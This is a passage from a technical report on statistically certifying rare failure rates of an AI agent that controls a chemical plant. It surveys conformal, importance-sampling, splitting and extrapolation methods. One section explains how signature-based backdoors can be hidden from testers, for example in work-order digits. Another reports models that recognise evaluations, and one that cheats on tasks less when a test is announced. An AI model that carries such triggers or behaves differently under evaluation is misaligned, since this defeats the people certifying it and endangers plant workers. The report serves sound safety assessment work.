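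Khanmohammadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the answering model's weights and controls the image. Their altered images did not work on other models, and JPEG compression cut the range over which the images could move the score by a quarter to two thirds. A plant that keeps its agent and predictor private is therefore harder to attack in this way, but one leaked file can remove that protection without changing the labelled sample or the certificate.

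### What the statistical replies buy

Several statistical methods relax the condition that labelled and future inputs are drawn in the same way. Most belong to conformal prediction, a family that uses the scores of labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Zhou and Wang point to weighted, adaptive and divergence-based versions as possible remedies for the overruns they observed. They tried a simple remedy, applying the strictest threshold that any group in the labelled data needed. In one setting, this reduced overruns from 27% of trials to 1%, but the share of accepted inputs fell from 62% to 2%.

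**Weights for a known shift.** If the assessor knows the density ratio Q(x)/D(x), they can weight each label by it. In the winter example, a cold-weather label counts 20 times and any other label about 0.8 times, so the weighted old sample reflects the new mix. This works well for common errors. For very rare ones, it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case, because a clean sample contains no failures to reweight and the bound must still allow for missed failures where the weights are highest. The assessor would still need 60 million old labels, whereas three million fresh labels in the winter proportions would be enough. Neither option helps against attackers, because the assessor doesn't know their Q.

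**Limits on each change.** Robust conformal methods let an attacker change every input, but only by a limited amount. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, build theirs on randomized smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to each input before processing it. The noise blurs the difference between neighbouring inputs, so a small change cannot alter the result very often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most d before the noise is drawn, an average failure rate of p rises to at most

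Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In one of their image experiments d/σ was 0.28, which would turn one in a million into at most 3.9 in a million. With d equal to σ, the limit would be about 87 in a million.

This guarantee holds against chosen inputs, and the increase is modest. The assessor still has to certify p first, which takes the usual three million labels, and the noise may make the system being certified perform worse. Zargarbashi and colleagues work at a tolerance of 5%. They define a false approval as accepting an input whose prediction the attacker has flipped, so a prediction that was wrong from the start does not count. Standard smoothing took 1,950 runs of the model per image and certified 70% of images. Their single-run check certified 56%, with a guarantee that holds on average over future images and not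 for each image separately.

In the plant, a distance limit makes sense for an attacker who can shift a temperature sensor's reading by half a degree. It makes less sense for maintenance notes, because an attacker who can write a whole new note can exceed any limit an assessor might define for small edits, such as the insertion of a few tokens.

**Limits on the whole distribution.** Other methods give a guarantee for every Q within a certain divergence of D. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different, but it works poorly for rare failures. Suppose failures have a probability of one in a million under D, and an attacker replaces one input in a hundred with a failing one. The failure rate rises ten thousandfold to about 1%, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats because 99% of the inputs are unchanged.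 To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million for every distribution that close to D, the assessor would have to certify a rate below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰ under D.

**Calibration on attacked data.** An assessor can also attack the labelled inputs before using them to set the threshold. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, did this for image classifiers that return a set of possible labels and aim to include the right one 90% of the time. If the same attack is used in calibration and in deployment, the ordinary guarantee holds again because the calibration and deployment inputs are alike. With a suitable calibration attack, the classifiers included the right label between 88% and 92% of the time across a range of attack strengths in deployment.

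Their attacks took a single step along the gradient, which is among the simplest methods available. A stronger attacker would produce inputs unlike those in calibration. Similarly, in a preliminary trial by Qian and Xing, an earlier robust method designed for attacks limited by Euclidean distance lost its coverage when the attack instead limited the change to each pixel. A tolerance of two percentage points is also 20,000 times larger than a target of one in a million.

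An attacker may want to make a system less useful rather than cause an error. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that makes the sets of possible labels as large as possible, without needing to know the error level the defender chose. The equivalent attack on a gate would lower the scores of good commands until they all went to human reviewers, so the gate would accept almost nothing even though its certificate remained true.

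**Adjusting the threshold in use.** Online methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, drop the assumption about how inputs arise altogether. They correct the threshold after each result. Let λₜ be the threshold for command t, and let errₜ be 1 if the gate accepts that command and it turns out to be a failure, and 0 otherwise. With a target rate α and a step size γ, the rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ × (errₜ − α).

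The threshold jumps after a failure and otherwise drifts slowly down. Adding up the changes over T commands gives

total failures = αT + (λ at the end − λ at the start) / γ.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a gate with a threshold of 1 or more accepts nothing. The threshold can therefore never exceed 1 by more than one step. This gives the second term a fixed upper bound, and the average failure rate approaches α or less over time. The result holds for any sequence of inputs, including one an attacker chooses after watching the gate.

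For example, with α = 10⁻⁶, γ = 0.1 and a starting threshold of 0.9, the total over the first million commands must be less than three. But the first two commands can both be catastrophes. The threshold is then almost 1.1 and takes about a million more commands to fall back below 1. Until it does, every command goes to a person. This lasts 9.5 years for a single column but about a day for the fleet, after which the gate can admit another catastrophe.

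The rule also requires feedback, soon after each accepted command, on whether that command was a failure. It can be adjusted after frequent, minor mistakes, such as slightly wrong purity targets. But for a failure that the owner can tolerate only once in a thousand years, the adjustment would come only after the accident.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The attackers so far had to find a failure that already existed, but someone who trains the model can plant one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will detect. A black-box test submits inputs and observes outputs without looking inside the model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa explain in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the proof assumes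 only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures and works roughly as follows.

1. The trainer creates a secret key, which can sign messages, and a public key, which can only check signatures.
2. The trainer adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
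3. If the signature is invalid, the model behaves exactly like a clean one. If it is valid, the model gives the output that the trainer wants.
4. With the secret key, the trainer can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by changing it slightly so that it carries a valid signature.

A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference from a clean model. At a common security level of 128 bits, a blind guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. In the example plant, the signature could be hidden in the digits of a work-order number. The agent would pass the zero-failure test, and its certificate would be correct for the operational distribution. It would also pass any feasible search by testers without the key, however they adapted their inputs.

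Inspecting the weights helps against this simple version, because anyone who knows what to look for can see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave two constructions that efficient tests cannot detect even with full access to the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the one for random Fourier features, a technique that passes the input through randomly chosen waves before learning from it. This construction depends on the conjectured difficulty of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the Fourier version, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs even stronger than those the backdoor provides.

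Later work has removed some of these limits. A 2024 construction covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which is not true of a pre-trained model's weights. It extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers.

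Bogdanov and colleagues describe a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks. Their honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution over all weights, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind a model is. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which could be used to disguise a dangerous plant state as a normal one. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, a structure that ordinary language models do not have.

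This rules out a general test for such backdoors, though it is not evidence that any deployed model contains one. An assessor who wants to exclude a backdoor therefore has to rely on knowing who trained the model and how. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and three other colleagues, instead studies how to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

### Models that recognise tests

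Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker, if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve models, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, would rank the pair correctly about 76% to 89% of the time. Evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. By contrast, in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the blogger peralice, a line announcing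 a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, labels from announced tests could understate such a model's failure rate by a factor of five, and collecting more of them would not reduce the error. The plant's assessor can avoid the most obvious cues by labelling a random sample of commands that the agent has already issued in normal operation, instead of staging a test.

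## Estimating rare rates by importance sampling and splitting

If testers sample randomly from normal operation, almost every command they label is harmless. Importance sampling instead draws commands from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the count to estimate the failure rate in normal operation. It measures the rate of accidental failures, so it does not help against attackers, who choose their own distribution.

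*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that assesses the safety of industrial systems, divides the estimation of a rare failure rate into three stages: finding the region where failures are likely, testing it heavily, and calculating what the results imply for ordinary operation. The calculation is simple, and errors usually come from the search for the region.

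### The estimator and its ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the operational distribution of accepted inputs, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, from which the assessor draws. As before, e(x) is the elicitation probability, the chance that the output for x is a failure. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

r = Σ p(x) e(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × e(x).

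The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. The assessor therefore draws n inputs from q, labels the outputs, and computes

r̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) Eᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and Eᵢ is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it is not. If the proposal makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in operation, a failure on that input counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q(x) is above zero for every input that can both occur and fail.

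The assessor must be able to calculate the weights. This is easy for a language model's outputs, because the model assigns a probability to every word it produces. It is harder for plant readings and maintenance notes, because someone must first model how often each combination occurs.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(r̂) = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)² e(x)/q(x) − r²].

If q equals p, this reduces to r(1 − r)/n, the variance of ordinary sampling. The standard error as a fraction of r is then about 1/√(nr), so measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes 100 million labels.

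The best proposal is easy to describe if each input either always fails or never does. It is

q*(x) = p(x) e(x) / r,

which is the operational distribution restricted to the failure set. Every draw is then a failure with weight exactly r, and a single draw gives the right answer with no variance at all. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires the failure set and the value of r in advance, but practical methods try to approximate it. If failures also depend on the model's own randomness, the best proposal over inputs is proportional to p(x)√e(x), and some variance remains.

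### A precise measurement that misses most of the risk

Suppose the engineers at the example plant suspect that the agent mishandles readings from a frozen level sensor during a cold start. These readings make up two in a million operational inputs, and the agent fails on half of them, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁶. The assessor draws 99% of the test inputs from these readings and 1% from ordinary operation.

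Each suspect reading is now about 495,000 times as common as in operation, so each failure on one has a weight of about 2.02 × 10⁻⁶. In 400 draws the assessor can expect about 198 failures, and the estimate is

(198/400) × 2.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

The standard error is 5%. Ordinary sampling would need 400 million labels for the same precision.

Suppose the agent also fails whenever a maintenance note gives a pressure in an obsolete unit. Such a note appears with probability 10⁻⁵ in operation, and never together with a frozen sensor. Only the 1% of draws that come from ordinary operation can include one, so each draw from the proposal has a 10⁻⁷ probability of including one. The chance that 1,000 draws include at least one is about 1 in 10,000.

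The assessor will therefore almost certainly report a failure rate of one in a million, with a standard error of 3%, when the true rate is eleven in a million. The assessor cannot detect the mistake from the data, because the standard error is calculated only from the draws that occurred.

The estimator is still unbiased. About once in 10,000 repetitions, a draw includes an obsolete unit, whose failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate by 100/1,000, to about 10%. If 9,999 assessors report one in a million and one reports 10%, all of their estimates are wrong, but the average is correct.

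Drawing more often from ordinary operation reduces the problem but also gives up the advantage. If half the draws came from operation, the assessor would need about 600,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing an obsolete unit, compared with 300,000 under ordinary sampling.

### Why the label bound still holds

An assessor may want a certificate instead of an estimate. Suppose n draws from the proposal contain no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate under q is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The step that limited the damage from a change of inputs now converts this into a limit for ordinary operation:

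r = Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) e(x) ≤ W × 3/n,

where W is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) on the failure set. If the proposal makes every failing input at least 100 times as common, W is at most 1/100, and 30,000 clean labels are enough to certify one in a million.

However, an assessor who has seen no failures does not know where the failure set is. Without an assumption about its location, W has to be the largest ratio over all inputs, which is never below 1. If p(x) were smaller than q(x) for every input, the values of p would add up to less than the values of q, but both add up to 1. The largest ratio equals 1 only when the two distributions are the same, so any other proposal needs more samples than ordinary sampling to give a certificate without assumptions.

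| Draws | Assumption about failures | Largest p/q where failures may lie | Clean labels to certify 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from operation | None | 1 | 3.0 million |
| Half from operation, half suspect readings | None | 2 | 6.0 million |
| 1% from operation, 99% suspect readings | None | 100 | 300 million |
| 1% from operation, 99% suspect readings | Only suspect readings can fail | 2.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |

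Five labels are enough in the last row because the suspect readings make up just two in a million inputs, so the labels only have to show that no more than about half of those readings fail. Almost all of the assurance comes from assuming that no other input can fail, and the labels do not test that assumption.

Choosing inputs cleverly can't help in general, because the bad system in the earlier proof of the label bound has the same small chance of failing on every input. Its failure rate is therefore the same under every proposal distribution.

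Importance sampling does improve a certificate when there are failures to measure. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that holds for any number of weighted draws:

r ≤ r̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted results, β is the risk of a false certificate, and W is the largest possible weight. Every proposal includes some ordinary draws. If these make up a share s of the total, no weight can exceed 1/s. A good proposal reduces V and with it the middle term, but it cannot reduce the last term below its value at W = 1. When no draw fails, only the last term remains. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/n, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes at least 8.6 million clean labels, nearly three times as many as the zero-failure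 test.

They tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to stay within a height range. They trained a statistical model to recognise the starting conditions that led to failure, then took 15% of the draws from that region. With a million runs, their upper bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 0.0137. This is an improvement, but the failure rate was above 1%. The learned region also missed some failures, though the bound remained valid because the mixture included ordinary draws.

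DNV adds that any such bound depends on a simulator that matches the real system and on the right operational distribution. In the plant, a wrong estimate of how often sensors freeze would scale every weight by the same factor, and drawing more samples would not correct the error.

### When the predictor is confidently wrong

An assessor could use the success predictor to choose a proposal, labeling more of the commands that scored just above the threshold, where mistakes should be most common. Suppose these borderline commands make up 10% of accepted commands and receive 90% of the labels. The ratio p/q is then 1/9 for borderline commands and 9 for the rest.

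If every failure is borderline, the assessor needs about 333,000 clean labels to certify a failure rate of one in a million. If failures may also occur among the confident commands, the assessor needs 27 million. The assessor has to choose between these numbers before seeing a failure, which means deciding whether to trust the predictor under test.

An acceptance gate makes the predictor especially hard to trust. The gate has already sent low-scoring commands to a person, so any dangerous command that remains is one the predictor misjudged. For example, a drifting sensor could mislead both the agent and the predictor, and the resulting command would get a high score. The assessor's proposal distribution would give such commands only a ninth of the labels that random sampling would.

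Reversing the proposal to favor confident commands gains little, because they already make up 90% of the total. Labeling only these commands reduces the number of labels required from 3.0 million to 2.7 million and leaves the borderline commands untested.

A guide based on physical consequences can save much more labelling. Suppose only commands that raise the pressure setpoint can overpressure the column, and these make up 1% of accepted commands. An assessor who labels only those commands needs 30,000 clean labels. The saving is legitimate if the engineers can prove from the plant's design that no other command can cause the failure. If they forget that reducing the cooling flow also raises the pressure, the certificate may be false, and none of the 30,000 labels will reveal the error.

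### Learning a proposal from observed failures

A computer can search for a good proposal automatically if it has some failures to start from. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of one in 100,000. They wrote nine question templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three small language models and decided each model's answer by majority vote over several attempts.

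The failures followed patterns. In a question about fruit harvests, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when the field had an area of 35 units, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns.

1. Begin with every name and number equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of questions and keep the ones that the model answers wrongly.
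3. Make the values in those questions more likely, using the weights p/q to correct for earlier changes.
4. Blend the result with the previous proposal and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix in some draws from the original distribution, then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For the harvest question with a vote over 16 attempts, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. With a vote over eight attempts, the reduction on the same question was only about threefold, and no other combination of model and question gave more than about a seventeenfold reduction. On a question about popcorn, where the same model's errors were more scattered, there was almost no reduction. Voting helped because it removed occasional errors and left those the model made consistently.

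The failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures were also well above the five-nines level, with the lowest at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. When a batch contains no failures, step 3 cannot update the proposal. For pairs of model and question with no failures at all, they reported the ordinary binomial bound after a million draws, 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. Those draws came from a store of earlier answers, so they were not a million fresh tests. The only results below one in 100,000 therefore came from plain counting rather than importance sampling.

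### Drawing answers from a less safe model

Measuring the elicitation probability of a single input requires a proposal distribution over outputs instead of inputs. Angell and colleagues needed such a method because a model's harmful answers can be too rare to appear in a small sample, as they showed in a test with 10,000 answers to each harmful request.

Their proposal is an altered version of the model under test. They record its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model is running makes harmful answers more likely, a technique called activation steering. They then draw answers from the steered model and weight each one by

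P(answer | original model) / P(answer | steered model).

Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model might almost never give those answers, in which case the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the two models close together. They could mix the two models' probabilities at each word, or use the steered model for the first few words and the original for the rest. They chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

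The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the 10,000 ordinary ones they were compared with, and the results generally agreed. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 samples could be enough. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its labels came from an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so there is little direct evidence of the method's accuracy at rates much below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4. An estimate that small is reliable only if the steered model readily produces every important kind of harmful answer. If it tends towards one kind and the original model is more likely to give another, the estimate can be too low for the same reason as in the example of the obsolete unit.

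Small changes in wording also had large effects. The language model Grok-3 reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it a more effective attack. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from zero to 14%. A plant assessor who measured the agent's response to one maintenance note would therefore know little about its response to a paraphrase.

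### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score s(x) that rises as the system gets closer to failing, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is failure itself. Nothing can pass a high level without passing the lower ones, so

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

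If there are six levels and each conditional probability is one in ten, the product is one in a million. Estimating a probability of one in ten takes only a modest sample.

For the example plant, the score could be the highest pressure the simulator predicts over the next thirty minutes. The assessor would proceed as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 sets of readings from the operational distribution and simulate the agent's command for each.
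2. Set the first level at the pressure that the top 100 runs exceed.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the top 100.
4. Change each copy at random in many small steps. Reject any step that takes the pressure below the level, and accept or reject the others by a rule that preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining readings.
5. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until at least a tenth of the runs overpressure the column.
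6. Multiply the fractions that passed each level, including the fraction of the final group that failed.

With six levels, each passed with probability one in ten, the relative standard error is at best √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23%. If each copy takes 20 steps between levels, splitting needs about 100,000 simulated runs, compared with about 19 million for ordinary sampling at the same precision. Splitting continues until it produces actual failures, whereas tail extrapolation predicts the failure rate from milder events.

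This saving depends on the score rising gradually as runs get closer to failure. A frozen sensor might lead to steadily worse commands as the temperature falls, so runs with high pressure are good starting points for finding runs with even higher pressure. When a maintenance note contains an obsolete unit, the pressure is dangerous for that note but normal for every similar one, so the score cannot be used to guide the copies towards it. Splitting would then measure the frozen-sensor failures and miss those caused by the obsolete unit, just as importance sampling did. A backdoor that requires a valid digital signature is an extreme case, because a nearly valid signature has no effect.

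### Tests against known probabilities

Researchers can check these methods on events that are rare but still measurable with a very large sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this kind of test for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments. The rare event was the model giving its highest probability to one particular next token (a word or part of a word).

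They ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs to find the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 tokens for each model and distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that budget, ordinary sampling would usually miss a given token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods were forms of importance sampling. The simpler one treats each position in the input separately and makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the score of the target output. The other moves from one input to the next by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Wu and Hilton adapted it from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. They point out that any search for failures can become an importance sampler if the assessor can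 calculate the weights.

The rival approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding an input that causes the event. Its main version takes the model's final internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a chosen direction and the other containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part yields n² artificial activations, about 4.3 billion from 65,536 model calls. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. The calculation is valid if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton constructed them only to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker property. They also tried a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

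They measured errors by the Itakura–Saito loss,

r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true probability r to the estimate r̂. The averages over the eight distributions were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
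| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best but was still inaccurate. Its loss of 1.48 is the same as if its estimates were all 3.8 times too low or all 11 times too high. More samples improved activation extrapolation only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption limited its accuracy.

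Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failures to estimate their probability. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet a reasonable estimate of that output's probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, because the function behaves as if its output were random. This estimate comes from understanding the mechanism, so its accuracy depends on that understanding.

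In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the benchmark and found that the importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's results with a curve fitted to other tokens' true probabilities. An assessor would not have true probabilities to fit, so the losses in the table make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

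Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations. The score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, and the levels rise until the target token ranks first. Working with activations avoids the difficulty of making small changes to text, but it requires a model of how activations are distributed. They fitted one with heavier tails than a bell curve to activations from ordinary inputs.

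The best method depended on the loss function. When the loss penalized under- and overestimates about equally, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better because they tended to overestimate. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, for example, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

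The unequal penalty suits an acceptance gate better, since an overestimate means extra human reviews and an underestimate lets failures through. But a method that overestimated on these small models could underestimate on another, because its upward bias comes from a false independence assumption, which isn't guaranteed to produce overestimates.

With splitting on activations, the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, where accuracy matters most, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certification. The benchmark's reference probabilities are also uncertain at the lowest end. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Checking these methods at one in a trillion with the same precision would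 take a thousand times as many samples.

Both studies used models far smaller than those in current use, inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, and a single output token. A plant agent's failure may depend on a long chain of reasoning over related readings, and nobody has shown that the methods are equally accurate in such cases.

### Lower bounds that can condemn a model

Some calculations give a lower bound on the probability of harm with no statistical uncertainty, though an upper bound would be more useful. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too. The total probability of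 the harmful branches found so far cannot exceed the true probability of harm.

The search method uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to explore first. If the activations are a poor guide, the resulting bound on the probability of harm is weaker but still valid. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B about making an explosive, the method gave a proven lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound was 5.2%.

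The search did not improve the upper bounds, which came from ordinary sampling and ranged from about 4% to 28% across the experiments. In principle, the search tree could also provide an upper bound, because the probability of harm is at most 1 minus the total probability of the harmless answers found. To prove a limit of one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of 99.9999%, which is hopeless for free text. This is feasible for an agent that picks directly from a short menu of setpoints, because the model's output then gives the probability of each choice, but the result would apply to only one set of readings.

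A lower bound can still justify rejecting a system. Suppose one set of readings makes up a thousandth of the fleet's accepted inputs, and a search proves that the agent's chance of issuing a catastrophic command given those readings is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Those readings alone contribute at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure rate, which is about 150 times the fleet's thousand-year target.

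## Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Importance sampling and splitting both work by producing failures. If a test produces none, an assessor can still measure how close each input came to producing one. A run of harmless commands is more reassuring if each had a one in a trillion chance of being dangerous than if each had a one in a hundred chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) builds a forecasting method on this idea. The method measures near misses on a few hundred inputs, finds the trend among the closest ones, and extends it to the much larger number of inputs the system will receive in use.

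### Scoring inputs that did not fail

Suppose the assessor of the example plant runs the agent once on each of 1,000 sets of readings, and every command is safe. The zero-failure bound depends only on the number of runs, so it is 0.3% however close the agent came to failing. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it picks one, and the assessor can use these probabilities to measure how close each input came to causing a failure. They give the input's elicitation probability p, here the chance that the agent would have issued a dangerous setpoint. If the highest p in the sample is 10⁻¹², no input came close to causing a failure, but if it is 0.5, the agent had an even chance of failing on that input.

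The calculation is easy when the dangerous output is one particular number or menu choice, since a single run of the model gives its probability. When the model could word a dangerous output in many ways, the assessor has to sample repeatedly or use an estimate that takes less compute, such as the steered sampling of Angell and colleagues.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability into an elicitation score,

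ψ = −ln(−ln p).

| Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | −3.32 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

A higher probability always gives a higher score, so the order of the inputs stays the same. Scores can take any value, so a line drawn through them never leads to a probability below 0 or above 1.

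### Why the tail might be straight

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. On a plot of score against the logarithm of rarity, the worst inputs then lie on a straight line.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled. If the distribution of this maximum settles down as the number of draws grows, it must approach one of three families. One of them is the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding x is

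1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)).

For large x the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is tiny, the chance of exceeding x is about e^(−(x−μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The tail of the individual scores has the same shape as the tail of their maximum.

The theorem does not determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with the training of language models. A model's loss is an average of −ln p for the correct next word, and the logarithm of this loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so ln(−ln p) for the worst query might fall linearly with ln n. This is a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that a given model's tail is straight. Many familiar distributions do not have straight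 tails, including the normal distribution and any distribution with an upper limit.

### Fitting and extending the line

The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw m inputs at random from the distribution expected in use.
2. Find the elicitation probability of each and convert it to a score.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all inputs exceed.
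4. Fit a and b by ordinary least squares, predicting the logarithms of these fractions from the scores.
5. For a deployment of n inputs, set the fraction to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Jones and colleagues do not state the fractions used in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred them from the plotted points.

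The line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. It also gives the fraction of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds any chosen value, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

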